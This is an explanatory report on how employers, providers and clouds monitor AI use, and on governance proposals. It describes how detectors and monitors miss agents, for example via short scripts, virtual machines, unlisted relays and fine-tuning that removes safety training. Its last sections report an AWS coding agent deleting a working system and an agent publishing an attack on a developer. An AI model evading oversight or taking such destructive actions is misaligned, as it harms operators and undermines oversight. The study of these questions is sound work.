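Canale and Soulis measured how long a detector can use the DNS cache to identify an open connection to an AI service. In each of three repetitions, they started agents that each kept one connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq, and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. Every connection stayed open to the end, but the detector could not identify any of them after 295 seconds, because the names had expired from the cache. OpenAI's entries last at most a minute. The detector identified the connection to OpenAI for 55 seconds in one repetition, for ten seconds in another, and not at all in the third.

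Suppose the developer's agent opens one such connection in the morning and keeps it open for hours. Unless some program looks up the name again, the detector has at most five minutes to identify the service. An hourly scan has about a one in twelve chance of falling within those five minutes.

Other agents connect only from time to time. In a second experiment, an agent contacted Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. In 40 scans at random intervals, the detector found the agent in 15 (38 per cent), but caught both the connection and a shell in only four. If the provider had shared its addresses with other websites, the detector would have needed to see both, and only those four scans would have counted as detections.

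How often the detector would find the insurer's agents depends on how long they run. If each hourly scan has an independent 38 per cent chance of detecting a running agent, eight scans would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding one that runs all working day. An agent that runs for ten minutes a day would overlap with a scan on only one day in six, so the detector would find it on about 6 per cent of days. Over 20 working days, the chance of finding it at least once would be roughly 70 per cent. Hourly scans could help the insurer learn over several months which agents its staff use, but they would rarely catch a short script in time to stop a leak.

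Scanning more often would take little processor time. A typical scan took 154 milliseconds, and 24 scans used less than ten seconds of processor time, so scanning every five minutes would use about two minutes a day. But more frequent scans would make the timeline of each person's work with agents almost continuous, which the insurer would find harder to justify, and they would still often miss the connection to OpenAI.

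In separate tests, the detector missed an agent that used a relay listed in neither the detector's catalogue nor the laptop's settings. It also missed one that ran for only five seconds, and one that ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the laptop whose programs Windows does not list. People can do any of these things without trying to hide, since developers often write short scripts and use virtual machines for ordinary work.

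Canale and Soulis accept that a determined user with administrator rights can defeat the detector. They advise companies to take those rights away from ordinary users, to investigate any laptop that stops sending reports, and to look for unknown relays on the network. Their design is mainly for employees who have not read or have forgotten the policy.

### Other ways to monitor a laptop

Companies can already buy several kinds of laptop monitoring software, which differ in what they can find and whether the user learns of it.

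| Method | Home-made agents | Local models | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | No | Installed programs only | No |
| Browser extension or managed browser | No | Only through a web page | Possible on the page |
| Continuous process logging | If they contact a known AI service | Partly | Not by itself |
| Microsoft's agent discovery | No known method | Named programs, such as Ollama | Not when it finds an agent |
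| Agent Detector | While running, if it can identify the service | Usual ports and known libraries | Yes |

Most large companies keep an inventory of the software people have installed. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), an article promoting a product from the security firm Bitdefender, points out that such an inventory misses chatbots in the browser and assistants inside code editors. Bitdefender's product recognises more than 50 agents and 70,000 "skills", packages that give agents further abilities. It records which of these are present and how people have set them up, without reading prompts. Because it relies on recognising known software, it probably has trouble with home-made scripts, as other catalogues do.

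Browser tools suit the claims handler better than the developer. According to *AI Visibility Belongs on the Endpoint* (Hand, 2026), they can remove sensitive details before the handler submits a prompt, or stop the handler from pasting certain data into a chatbot. The handler would notice a blocked paste immediately, so the tool can explain the policy then. But a browser tool can't monitor an agent that runs outside the browser, or what happens on the laptop after a model replies.

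Continuous logging addresses Agent Detector's main weakness, which is timing. Microsoft's Sysmon records events as they happen, so a company could use it to flag any program that looks up the name of an AI service and then starts a shell. This would catch a script that ran for five seconds at 10.15, and the evidence would remain after the name had dropped out of the DNS cache. Canale and Soulis suggest this rule, which is untested. They note that it needs a system that can handle a large volume of data, and that it would not reveal an agent's settings or an installed agent that nobody has used.

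Hand, whose company sells continuous monitoring for laptops, would also collect prompts and answers and link each prompt to the files and programs the agent touched afterwards. If an agent at the insurer deleted a folder of claims, an investigator could see in one place what the developer asked for and what the agent did. Without that link, the investigator would have to match the proxy's log of prompts with a separate log of file changes.

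That is a real advantage, but Hand overstates it by calling this "the only complete picture" of an organisation's AI use. Monitoring a device does not capture the work of an agent that runs in a provider's data centre, and programs inside a virtual machine are hard to observe from outside it. This method also collects the most private information of any in the table. An employer in Europe would have to explain why a list of tools was not enough.

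Continuous logging may also produce many alarms. CrowdStrike, another security company, reports that its threat hunters now get 2.5 times as many leads from agents' activity as from people's. A lead is only a reason to look more closely, so the figure does not mean that agents carry out more attacks. Some of the difference probably arises because an agent's normal work, such as running a series of commands, resembles what an intruder would do.

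### Microsoft's discovery of local agents

Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its product would begin by detecting a single agent, OpenClaw. By June it could find more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS (Shteinberg, 2026, *The next frontier in endpoint security*). Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) reports that discovery left its preview stage in November and now covers more than 60 agents. It starts automatically on laptops that already run Defender, Microsoft's security software, if the company using them has at least a Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 licence. Digital Matters could not establish whether a cheaper package popular with small firms would work.

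For each agent, Microsoft records the user, the device, the version and when its software first detected the agent. It also records the MCP servers in the agent's settings and whether the agent may act without asking for approval. These records partly show which tools the agent on a particular laptop has, which public download figures could not. Agent Detector reads some of the same settings, but the tested version looked only in the user's main folders and would miss tools that a developer had set up for a single project. The settings show which tools an agent could use, but not whether it has used them.

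Defender can also map what an agent could reach through its user's accounts. In Shteinberg's example, the ChatGPT desktop program has no cloud storage access of its own, but it runs on a laptop linked to an account that can open stored files and encryption keys. A security team might deal with that laptop before one whose user can open only harmless files. The map shows only possible access, so it can't establish whether the agent opened anything.

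Expanding Microsoft's list from 20 names to 60 does not solve the problem of home-made agents. Canale and Soulis found no method in Microsoft's documentation for detecting an agent that is not a known product. This gap may hardly matter if the insurer's developers mostly use Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, but if they mostly write their own scripts, the list could look complete while missing most of the agents.

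Microsoft's scans don't notify the user, but a separate feature does when it blocks malicious instructions to some agents. At its launch in June, it covered only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. In an independent analysis, *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, Miller (2026) calls this range of agents "narrow but important". The notification concerns an attack on the agent, so it would not tell a developer whether the company had approved the agent.

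### What a fleet-wide trial would need to measure

Canale and Soulis propose running Agent Detector on a pilot group's laptops for a few weeks. The employer would first inform and consult staff as the law requires, and the program would report totals without showing notices. This would give a first estimate of how common unapproved agents are, how many are home-made, and how often the detector raises a false alarm.

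It would not show how many agents the detector missed, because its reports contain only what it found. For that, the researchers would need a second method on the same laptops, such as continuous logging on the machines of employees who agree to it. They could then estimate the total from the overlap. If logging found n₁ agents, Agent Detector found n₂, and both found m of the same ones, then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

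For example, if logging found 80 agents, the detector found 50, and 40 were the same, the estimated total would be 100, and the detector would have found half of them. The formula assumes that an agent found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That is unlikely here, because both methods work best on agents that contact well-known services and both miss those in virtual machines. The true total would probably be higher than 100. Having volunteers run the kinds of agents that are hard to find, as in the study proposed for name-based discovery, could show how much higher.

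The trial should also replace the synthetic agents' regular schedule with measurements of real work. Agent Detector's success depends on how much of the time a real agent has a connection the detector can identify, and how often a shell is open at the same moment. Continuous logging could measure both. The researchers could then calculate how many agents a scan every hour, or every ten minutes, would find.

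Counting false alarms requires checking each finding with the laptop's user. The results should separate developers from other staff, since a claims handler rarely runs anything that looks like an agent. They should also show how long each error lasts, because the notice returns at every scan while the detector finds an unapproved agent. One lasting error could interrupt the same developer 40 times in a working week.

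The trial's counts need careful interpretation too. Microsoft counts one type of agent, used by one person on one device, as a single agent even if it runs in 15 folders, while another product might count 15. On the first author's computer, Agent Detector also reported two background services belonging to Claude and Codex as active. These services run whether or not anybody uses the products, so a total that included them would overstate use.

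The catalogue will go out of date during the trial, and the researchers could measure how fast. An early version of Agent Detector reported traces of a GitHub program that was not on the computer, because a code editor had begun to use the same folder. If the researchers kept the original catalogue on half the laptops for six months and updated it on the other half, the difference in results would show how much less accurate detection becomes when a company stops maintaining the catalogue.

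Finally, the trial should test whether the notice changes what people do. The researchers could choose at random which departments see it, then compare how many unapproved agents remain on each group's laptops after a few months. If fewer remain in the departments that saw the notice, people might have switched to approved tools or moved their agents to computers the company does not manage. An anonymous survey of both groups could help distinguish between these explanations.

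## What providers and clouds can see, and what every layer misses

Requests reach a model provider's servers in a form the model can read, so the provider has the best view of the text. It doesn't have to guess what an encrypted message contains or scan a laptop at the right moment. But it knows much less about who wrote the text and what they did with the answer.

### What a provider can record

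When the insurer's claims system sends a claim to a model, the provider can record the account and key it used, the time, the model and the number of tokens. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS in May 2026 and found that all four count the tokens for each request, as well as the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. These counts exist mainly for billing, but they give some idea of how the model is being used even without the text. A request with 6,000 input tokens and 20 output tokens probably contains a document that somebody wants a short verdict on, while one with 200 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens looks more like drafting.

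The provider also receives the prompt, any attached files and, if the software is an agent, a description of each tool the model may call. If the insurer's agent has a tool for refusing claims, the provider can see this in the request, whereas public download figures would not show it. The model's reply then contains the tool call. Anthropic cryptographically signs the model's reasoning, and Google also signs tool calls. When the agent sends this material back with its next request, the provider can check that its own model produced it. A valid signature on a tool call proves that the model called the tool for refusing the claim, but not that the insurer's system refused it.

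Accounts do not reliably identify individual users, because all the employees who use the insurer's claims system share one key. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances, but Ansari distinguishes ordinary account checks from the full identity checks that regulators require of banks.

Providers also keep evidence for different lengths of time. Google's standard retention period for abuse monitoring is 90 days, and 60 days for certain highly capable models, including some of Anthropic's. OpenAI's default is 30 days. An investigator who learns in March about a prompt from early January might still find it at Google, but probably not at OpenAI.

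### How providers look for misuse

No provider has enough staff to read every conversation, so providers use classifiers to pick out suspicious ones. A classifier may be a separate model, the main model checking its own work, or a fixed set of rules. It may examine the prompt, the answer or both. Ansari found that the four companies divide the work with their customers differently:

- Anthropic runs filters on its own servers and may slow, suspend or end a customer's access.
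- OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service, which they can call before or after the model answers.
- Google lets customers choose how strictly to filter four kinds of content, such as harassment, but they cannot adjust its filter for child sexual abuse material.
- AWS sells a filter that customers configure themselves.

If a regulator is told that a service "filters harmful content", it would therefore need to ask who sets the threshold and who can turn the filter off. Some requests pass through two companies' filters. For example, when a customer sends an image to Claude through Google's cloud, Google checks it for child sexual abuse material separately from Anthropic.

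These filters enforce the provider's policies, not the insurer's. An employee who pastes a customer's medical history into a private account may break the insurer's rules without triggering a filter for weapons or harassment.

Filters that judge one conversation at a time can also miss misuse spread over many accounts. Suppose 300 accounts each ask for one friendly comment about the same election candidate. No single request looks unusual, but a program that groups similar conversations would put the 300 together. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this kind of analysis and reports that the system helped the company detect coordinated misuse that was invisible in individual conversations. To act on such a finding, a provider must be able to trace the grouped conversations to their accounts, so a system used for enforcement cannot be completely anonymous.

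### Sharing summaries instead of conversations

For research, Anthropic can remove that link. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied summaries of conversations without seeing the conversations themselves. The system, now called Anthropic Insights, works as follows:

1. The researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?"
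2. Claude reads a random sample of conversations and answers every question about each one.
3. The system counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It sorts answers to open-ended questions into groups of similar ones, and Claude writes a short description of each group.
4. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
5. Anthropic's staff check the remaining descriptions before the researchers receive them.

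Groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 ordinary Claude conversations from April and May 2026, and the research organisation METR studied a similar number from Claude Code. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but had no say in their conclusions. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

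Before publishing the summaries, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They could not identify anyone, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. This is fairly good evidence that a competent outsider could not easily identify a user, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's own staff would have the same difficulty, because the company still holds the conversations.

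The summaries would be less useful to a regulator than to a social scientist. The pilot left out all data from Anthropic's business plans and its API, so neither the insurer's approved chatbot nor its claims system could have appeared in it. Rare misuse would probably be missing too. If one conversation in a million helped an attacker, a random sample of 250,000 would have only a 22 per cent chance of containing such a case, and even then the system would drop a group that small. Anthropic also edited or withheld groups covering between 3 and 4.3 per cent of the conversations in each study, including descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards. Publishing those descriptions could help other attackers, but a regulator would particularly want to see them.

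The summaries can also mislead. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and do not allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic advises researchers not to draw conclusions about harm from the answers to such questions. It also says that Claude's instructions for naming groups slightly favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so the group descriptions sometimes make safety problems sound worse than they were. It removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected the wording had produced misleading groups.

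### What providers disclose

Few companies publish even this much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information they could publish. The average score was about 41. On average, companies earned 43 per cent of the available points for monitoring after release, 29 per cent for the impact of their models and 25 per cent for usage data. Six, including Google and Meta, earned nothing for usage data. None published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

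Writer and IBM, which sell mainly to businesses, scored 100 and 80 per cent for usage data on the index, yet both say they lack important information about how customers use their models. A developer that lacks the information generally still earns the point if it says so and names who has it. That is a fair way to measure openness, but the public may still know little about how people use a model whose developer has a perfect score. A law that required developers to publish usage data would have the same problem with any developer that does not run the model for its customers.

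Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more recent and somewhat more encouraging. It reviewed more than 150 sources on 13 providers and found that the leading ones had made significant progress in sharing usage information since 2025. The public now has more information about AI use than ever, but still does not know how common serious incidents and other harms are. Providers do report child sexual abuse material, perhaps partly because American law requires them to, but the extent of other misuse remains unknown.

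### What a cloud company sees

A cloud company that only rents out machines sees far less than one that sells access to a model. Suppose the insurer rents a server with eight AI chips for a month and runs an open-weight model on it. The cloud company has its billing records and may also measure how busy the chips are and how much data enters and leaves. The billing records show 5,760 chip-hours whether the insurer uses them to assess claims, train a fraud detector or forecast floods. The cloud company does not normally read the prompts, which go to software the insurer controls.

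Goemans and colleagues consider three ways in which cloud companies could do more, and find serious obstacles to each.

**Identifying customers.** Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Critics cited by Goemans and colleagues consider such checks incompatible with privacy law. The checks would also identify only the customer, who might be a reseller or a front company. Even if the customer is honest, the cloud company would learn little from its name about what its staff do with the machines.

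**Examining content.** Where the cloud company runs the model, a very precise classifier could examine requests, and the company could keep logs only when it finds signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Rented machines are harder to monitor, and Goemans and colleagues think doing so may require advances in confidential computing. Confidential computing uses special hardware to hide data from the machine's owner while a program processes it, and can prove which program is running. In principle, a monitoring program could examine prompts inside the protected area and report only alarms, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that this would be legally and commercially viable on the necessary scale. Google and AWS already offer confidential computing, but Ansari found that none of the four companies offered it through their AI model APIs.

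**Looking for unusual patterns of computation.** An attacker searching software for flaws may run a model many times, but Goemans and colleagues are unsure that any resulting burst of activity would stand out. An attacker who made 100 attempts of 200,000 tokens each would use 20 million tokens, the same as an insurer that processed 5,000 claims overnight at 4,000 tokens each.

Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising in combination, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 of a cloud company's million customers are attackers. A content classifier catches 90 of them but also flags about 1,000 innocent customers, so only 8 per cent of the customers it flags are attackers. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the attackers it caught show a burst of computing, but only 5 per cent of the innocent customers it flagged do. Requiring both signals leaves 72 attackers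 and 50 innocent customers, so 59 per cent of the flagged customers are attackers, but the company misses 28 attackers instead of 10. Many of the 50 might be security firms that search for flaws legitimately, and the company could use verified identities to remove them.

Such a system would have to examine content, so it would not work on most rented machines. Cloud companies would also have to cooperate, because an attacker could split the work among several of them. Goemans and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud-level monitoring is feasible.

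### Twenty ways to govern a running model

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, covers providers and clouds. It lists 20 mechanisms for governing models while they run: six for monitoring, seven for verifying the evidence, and seven for enforcing limits. Ansari rates how close each is to practical use.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use | 15, including token counts, account identity, output filters and rate limits |
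| Near-term | The technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of further work | 2: proof that a model ran on protected hardware; logs of which parts of a model handled a request |
| Requires research and development | Important components are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2: mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware-backed certificate for each answer |
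| Speculative | Only the idea exists | 1: monitoring the energy and cost of each request |

The "deployable" rating for the 15 mechanisms in the first row means only that companies use the underlying technology, often for billing or customer service. A regulator could not necessarily rely on the results. For example, Ansari counts providers' reports of how a model performed in an evaluation as deployable, but an outsider has to trust that the provider ran the test honestly and reported the result in full.

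Ansari therefore also asks whom each mechanism would stop. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a user with a state's resources. Against a deployer (whoever runs the model) with a state's resources, 17 are inadequate and three offer partial protection: protected hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits. Almost all the mechanisms depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the servers, and a state can run its own. The partial rating for rate limits seems generous, because a state with enough servers can set its own limits.

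An engineer who had not worked on the paper also rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms, without seeing Ansari's ratings. They agreed on five. The engineer rated the other two, signed tool calls and access to a model's reasoning, "near-term", while Ansari had rated them "currently deployable". Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. The weighted version treats a disagreement of one step as much less serious than a disagreement of two or three.

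The raters agreed on five of the seven mechanisms (71 per cent), but would have agreed on about 39 per cent by chance, given how often each used each rating. They therefore gained 32 of the 61 points available above chance, which gives an unweighted kappa of only about 0.53. With so few mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. The check offers modest support for the readiness ratings and none for the finding about states, because nobody else rated how well the mechanisms would work against different adversaries. That finding depends mainly on the argument that a state can avoid other companies' servers, which is convincing without a score.

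The ratings will also go out of date. They rely on company documentation from May, and OpenAI's evaluation platform, part of the evidence for one of the 15 deployable mechanisms, was due to close on 30 November. Ansari searched the documentation for keywords instead of reading all of it.

### One question by four routes

Suppose an employee at the insurer asks a model whether the firm should pay a claim. The employee could use the approved chatbot in a browser, write a script that reaches a model through an aggregator, run a local model on the company laptop, or use a private chatbot account on a personal phone with a mobile connection.

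In the table, "network" and "device" mean what the insurer can learn from its own monitoring. Its network monitor compares names with a catalogue but does not decrypt traffic. Its laptop software records programs, connections and changes to files, but not prompts. The provider rents its machines from a cloud company, which sees the provider's total computing use but not individual requests.

| Route | Layer | Was AI used? | Which service, and who? | Prompt and answer? | What happened next? |
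|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved chatbot | Network | Yes | Service and laptop | No | No |
| Approved chatbot | Device | Yes | Service and employee | No | Traces on the laptop |
| Approved chatbot | Provider | Yes | Employee's work account | Both | No |
| Approved chatbot | Cloud | No | No | No | No |
| Script and aggregator | Network | Yes | Aggregator and laptop, but not the model | No | No |
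| Script and aggregator | Device | Yes | Aggregator, script and employee | No | Traces on the laptop |
| Script and aggregator | Provider | Yes | Model and aggregator, but not the employee | Both | Only what the script sends back |
| Script and aggregator | Cloud | No | No | No | No |
| Local model | Network | No | No | No | No |
| Local model | Device | If it recognises the program | Program and employee | No | Traces on the laptop |
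| Local model | Provider | No | No | No | No |
| Local model | Cloud | No | No | No | No |
| Personal phone | Network | No | No | No | No |
| Personal phone | Device | No | No | No | No |
| Personal phone | Provider | Yes | Private account, but not the employer | Both | No |
| Personal phone | Cloud | No | No | No | No |

The insurer could fill some of the gaps by collecting more data. Decrypting traffic would let it read the prompt sent to the approved chatbot, and perhaps the one sent by the script. Only software on the laptop could capture what the employee typed into the local model. Neither method would cover the phone. If the cloud company sold access to the model, it would take the provider's place in the table and see the text.

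An investigator looking into the script would need records from three companies. The insurer's records show which laptop contacted the aggregator and when, the aggregator's show whose account made the request and which model it used, and the provider may have the text of the request. The investigator would have to get all three sets of records before any of them expired, and match them by time.

The phone is a harder case because neither company has a reason to investigate. The provider may hold the customer's medical history, but does not know that it came from an insurer or that the employee had no right to share it. The insurer would recognise the problem if it saw the conversation, but has no sign that the conversation took place.

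No layer can establish that the employee took the model's advice. Even if the claims system shows a refusal five minutes after the request, the employee might have decided before asking.

### Open-weight models on unmanaged hardware

If the employee ran a local model on a home computer, every cell in the table would be "no", because the insurer doesn't manage the computer and no provider or cloud company is involved. Ansari notes that a model on the user's own hardware doesn't run through any platform that could monitor or limit it. Partnership on AI also finds that guidance on reporting the impact of open models is hard to put into practice, so less gets reported.

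The size of this gap depends on how good the models are. If the best open-weight model were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the same lag applied to a dangerous skill, closed providers' filters would delay unmonitored access to that skill by only about three months. The lag for a particular skill could be shorter or longer. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

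However, the best open-weight model is not necessarily one that the employee can run at home. A model's parameters have to fit in the computer's memory to run at a useful speed:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

People often compress models to four bits per parameter. A model with four billion parameters then needs about 2 gigabytes, and one with 30 billion needs about 15, plus some working memory, so a good laptop can run either. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters and would need about 500 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. A gap of only three months would therefore apply mainly to models that need a server. Laptop users would be further behind, though better small models and methods that use more computing for each answer can reduce the difference.

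An individual who wants a model nearly as good as the leading ones, without a provider's filters, will usually have to rent a server, which leaves a customer record and a bill. Checks on cloud customers would be most useful in this case, though they would not reveal the prompts. An organisation that can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on its own server can avoid leaving these records. Governments can too, which is why Ansari's mechanisms do so badly against states. Some networks split a single request among computers with different owners, so there may be no single host to ask for records.

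Whoever controls the hardware can also change the model. Ansari cites research by Qi and colleagues showing that further training can disable a model's safety training. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider could still stop the user with a separate filter or by suspending the account, but neither control exists when the user runs the model on their own server.

Monitoring at the target still works in these cases. If someone used a private copy of a model to break into the insurer's network, the insurer's security software could detect the intrusion, just as Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's unreleased models. But the insurer might never find out which model the attacker used, because no company would have a record of running it.

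## Proposals for joining usage monitoring to model rules

A developer can change its model but often does not know what its customers have connected to it. Employers may find this out but cannot change the model themselves, so several proposals would pass the information to the developer, usually through a public body that can require someone to act on it.

### Figures a government could request

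Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking companies for a short list of figures. Most would come from records that companies already hold. Analysts in a government department or AI safety institute would then compare the figures with surveys, economic statistics and reports of harm.

| Figure | Who usually holds it | What it could show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of requests | Company hosting the model | How fast AI use is growing | Coarse, and a survey may do as well |
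| Requests by industry or region | Company hosting the model | Whether a critical sector relies heavily on AI | May show competitors where to expand |
| Minutes per month when the model is unavailable | Company hosting the model | How much disruption outages cause | Competition already pushes hosts to limit outages |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Maker of the application | Which uses regulators should examine first | May show competitors where to expand |
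| How much applications use tools such as a web browser | Maker of the application | How far AI could act without people | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Anonymised conversations, with users' consent | Maker of the application | Whether people rely on AI too much, or safeguards fail | Privacy, and people who agree to share may not be typical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Company enforcing the usage rules | How much misuse there is | May help attackers |

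The list also includes downtime, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority already monitors for payment companies such as Visa. A model that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. That downtime might hardly matter to an insurer, but it would matter to a hospital that uses the model to sort emergency patients.

Britain's Office for National Statistics can get such figures from other industries in two ways. Payment companies send it regular totals, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it compel businesses to answer its surveys. Voluntary requests are more flexible, but the companies that cooperate most may not be typical. Compulsory requests reach every company, but they work well only if officials know enough to ask for the right data.

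Stein and colleagues do not say what level of any figure should lead to action. They expect officials to request a figure, see whether it helps, and then ask a better question. That suits research, but developers would not know when they had to act. A government could link the figures to model rules by setting a threshold in advance. For example, if hospitals' requests to one model passed a certain volume, its developer would have to test it on hospital work. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses such a threshold, placing extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU.

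Companies are likely to object that the figures would help their competitors. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but argue that publishing some of the information could encourage useful competition. A government could also promise to keep all the figures secret, but in other industries full confidentiality has sometimes put companies' commercial interests in conflict with public safety. Publishing broad totals after a delay would probably answer most of the objection, though the figures would still leave out models that people run locally.

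### Labelling and logging agents

Usage totals cannot show which agent sent a particular email. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, written when agents still struggled with simple tasks, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined three measures that could show this. They pointed out that two agents built on the same model can behave differently if users give them different tools or instructions. An agent may also start other agents, so stopping the first may not stop the work.

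- **Agent identifiers** tell whoever is dealing with an agent that it is an agent, and perhaps which one.
- **Real-time monitoring** analyses an agent's activity as it happens, so that somebody can step in.
- **Activity logs** record what the agent received and did, for later investigation.

Suppose the insurer's agent is arranging a car repair and, because of a fault, sends a garage's booking system 400 requests overnight. With an identifier, the garage could block that agent without blocking the insurer's staff, and could tell the insurer which agent was responsible. The company running the agent could have stopped it after the twentieth request if it had been monitoring in real time. The company could also use its log to find the instruction that started the problem. Here the identifier relies on the garage's record of the requests, which neither the insurer's network monitor nor the model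 provider would have. The garage sees only the requests sent to it, while the company running the agent can usually see everything the agent does.

Identifiers have made the most progress since 2024. Companies increasingly give agents their own credentials, separate from those of the people they work for. But some popular agents still ignore even the older robots.txt file, in which website owners list the pages automated visitors should not access. Real-time monitoring mostly operates inside individual products, so it may miss an agent's work when that work moves to another company's system. Standards for what agents should log are beginning to emerge, and Anthropic and Google already sign parts of the record, as described earlier. But an investigator with logs from three companies may still have to work out whether they describe the same event.

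One objection to identifiers is that criminals will not label their agents. Websites could refuse unlabelled agents, but only if they can recognise them, and an agent that controls an ordinary browser on a home computer can look just like its owner. Identifiers are therefore much better for tracing accidents than for catching attackers. They would still be useful in cases like the one at the garage, where the agent was trying to do its job.

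Chan and colleagues also recognised that these measures affect privacy and could concentrate power. A company that logs everything an agent does for a customer will learn a great deal about that customer. One answer is to keep more detailed logs for agents that can do more, since an agent that can make payments needs a fuller record than one that can only read a calendar. Chan and colleagues wanted more research on how to limit the harm and did not call for immediate adoption.

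### The EU's duties on use

The EU's AI Act contains a legal version of this exchange, but only for high-risk systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, some of those products, and systems intended for listed uses in eight areas, such as education, recruitment and the administration of justice. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it at work the deployer.

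Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to keep any system-generated logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

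Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. Deployers may supply some of the data. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

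These duties belong to the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, so they have little practical effect yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Many uses of general-purpose AI will remain outside the rules even then. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use. Military systems are also exempt. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because classification depends largely on the use the provider intends. A general assistant or coding agent may have no use on the Act's high-risk list. The list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention the handling of private insurance claims,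 so a model that helps set a customer's premium would be high-risk, while one that helps refuse the customer's claim probably would not.

Developers of the most capable models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, whatever the model was being used for. But this duty does not cover an unusual agent that has not yet harmed anyone.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act gives regulators poor information about agents. Providers supply much of it before a system goes on sale, and can generally meet the duty to update it through periodic reports. If a provider files a report in January and a customer gives the agent a payment tool in March, the regulator will still be relying in April on a description of an agent that could not spend money. The company that made the tool may have no duties under the Act, because toolmakers are often neither model providers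 nor system providers as the Act defines them.

One of their examples shows how much can go wrong without a reportable incident. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, where it sold metal cubes at a loss. A later version, at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nobody was hurt, and no single decision explained the loss. An agent with a larger budget could lose much more through the same kinds of mistake.

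Articles 26 and 73 of the Act require prompt warnings as well as periodic reports, but the warnings begin only when somebody recognises a risk or an incident. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer regulators to have "ongoing visibility" into how agents behave. A live feed from every agent would raise the problems of state surveillance described earlier, and the AI Office would have too few people to read it. The office had about 125 staff in late 2025, many of them working on other matters. METR, which mainly evaluates the risks of agents built on frontier models, employs 30 people for that narrower task. A less demanding reform would require a short notice whenever a high-risk agent gains a new kind of power, such as the ability to spend money. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that better rules will not be enough unless regulators have the staff and technology to use them.

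### Sharing warnings between companies

A provider that bans an attacker protects its own service, but the attacker can open an account with another company. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) proposes that providers share warning signs, as banks share signs of fraud. The paper is mainly about AI that operates outside human control, whether an agent that escapes and acquires its own computing power or an authorised agent that goes beyond what its operators intended. As an example of the second kind, it describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine task in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild a working system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

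Bollinger and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, digital investigation and arms control to learn whether open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect such cases. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has already found hundreds of incidents in conversations that users had posted online. In one, an AI agent published an attack on a software developer who had rejected its code. But this method only works if a user notices something odd and chooses to post it, and some posts may be staged. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that much of the best evidence is in the private records of model providers and cloud companies.

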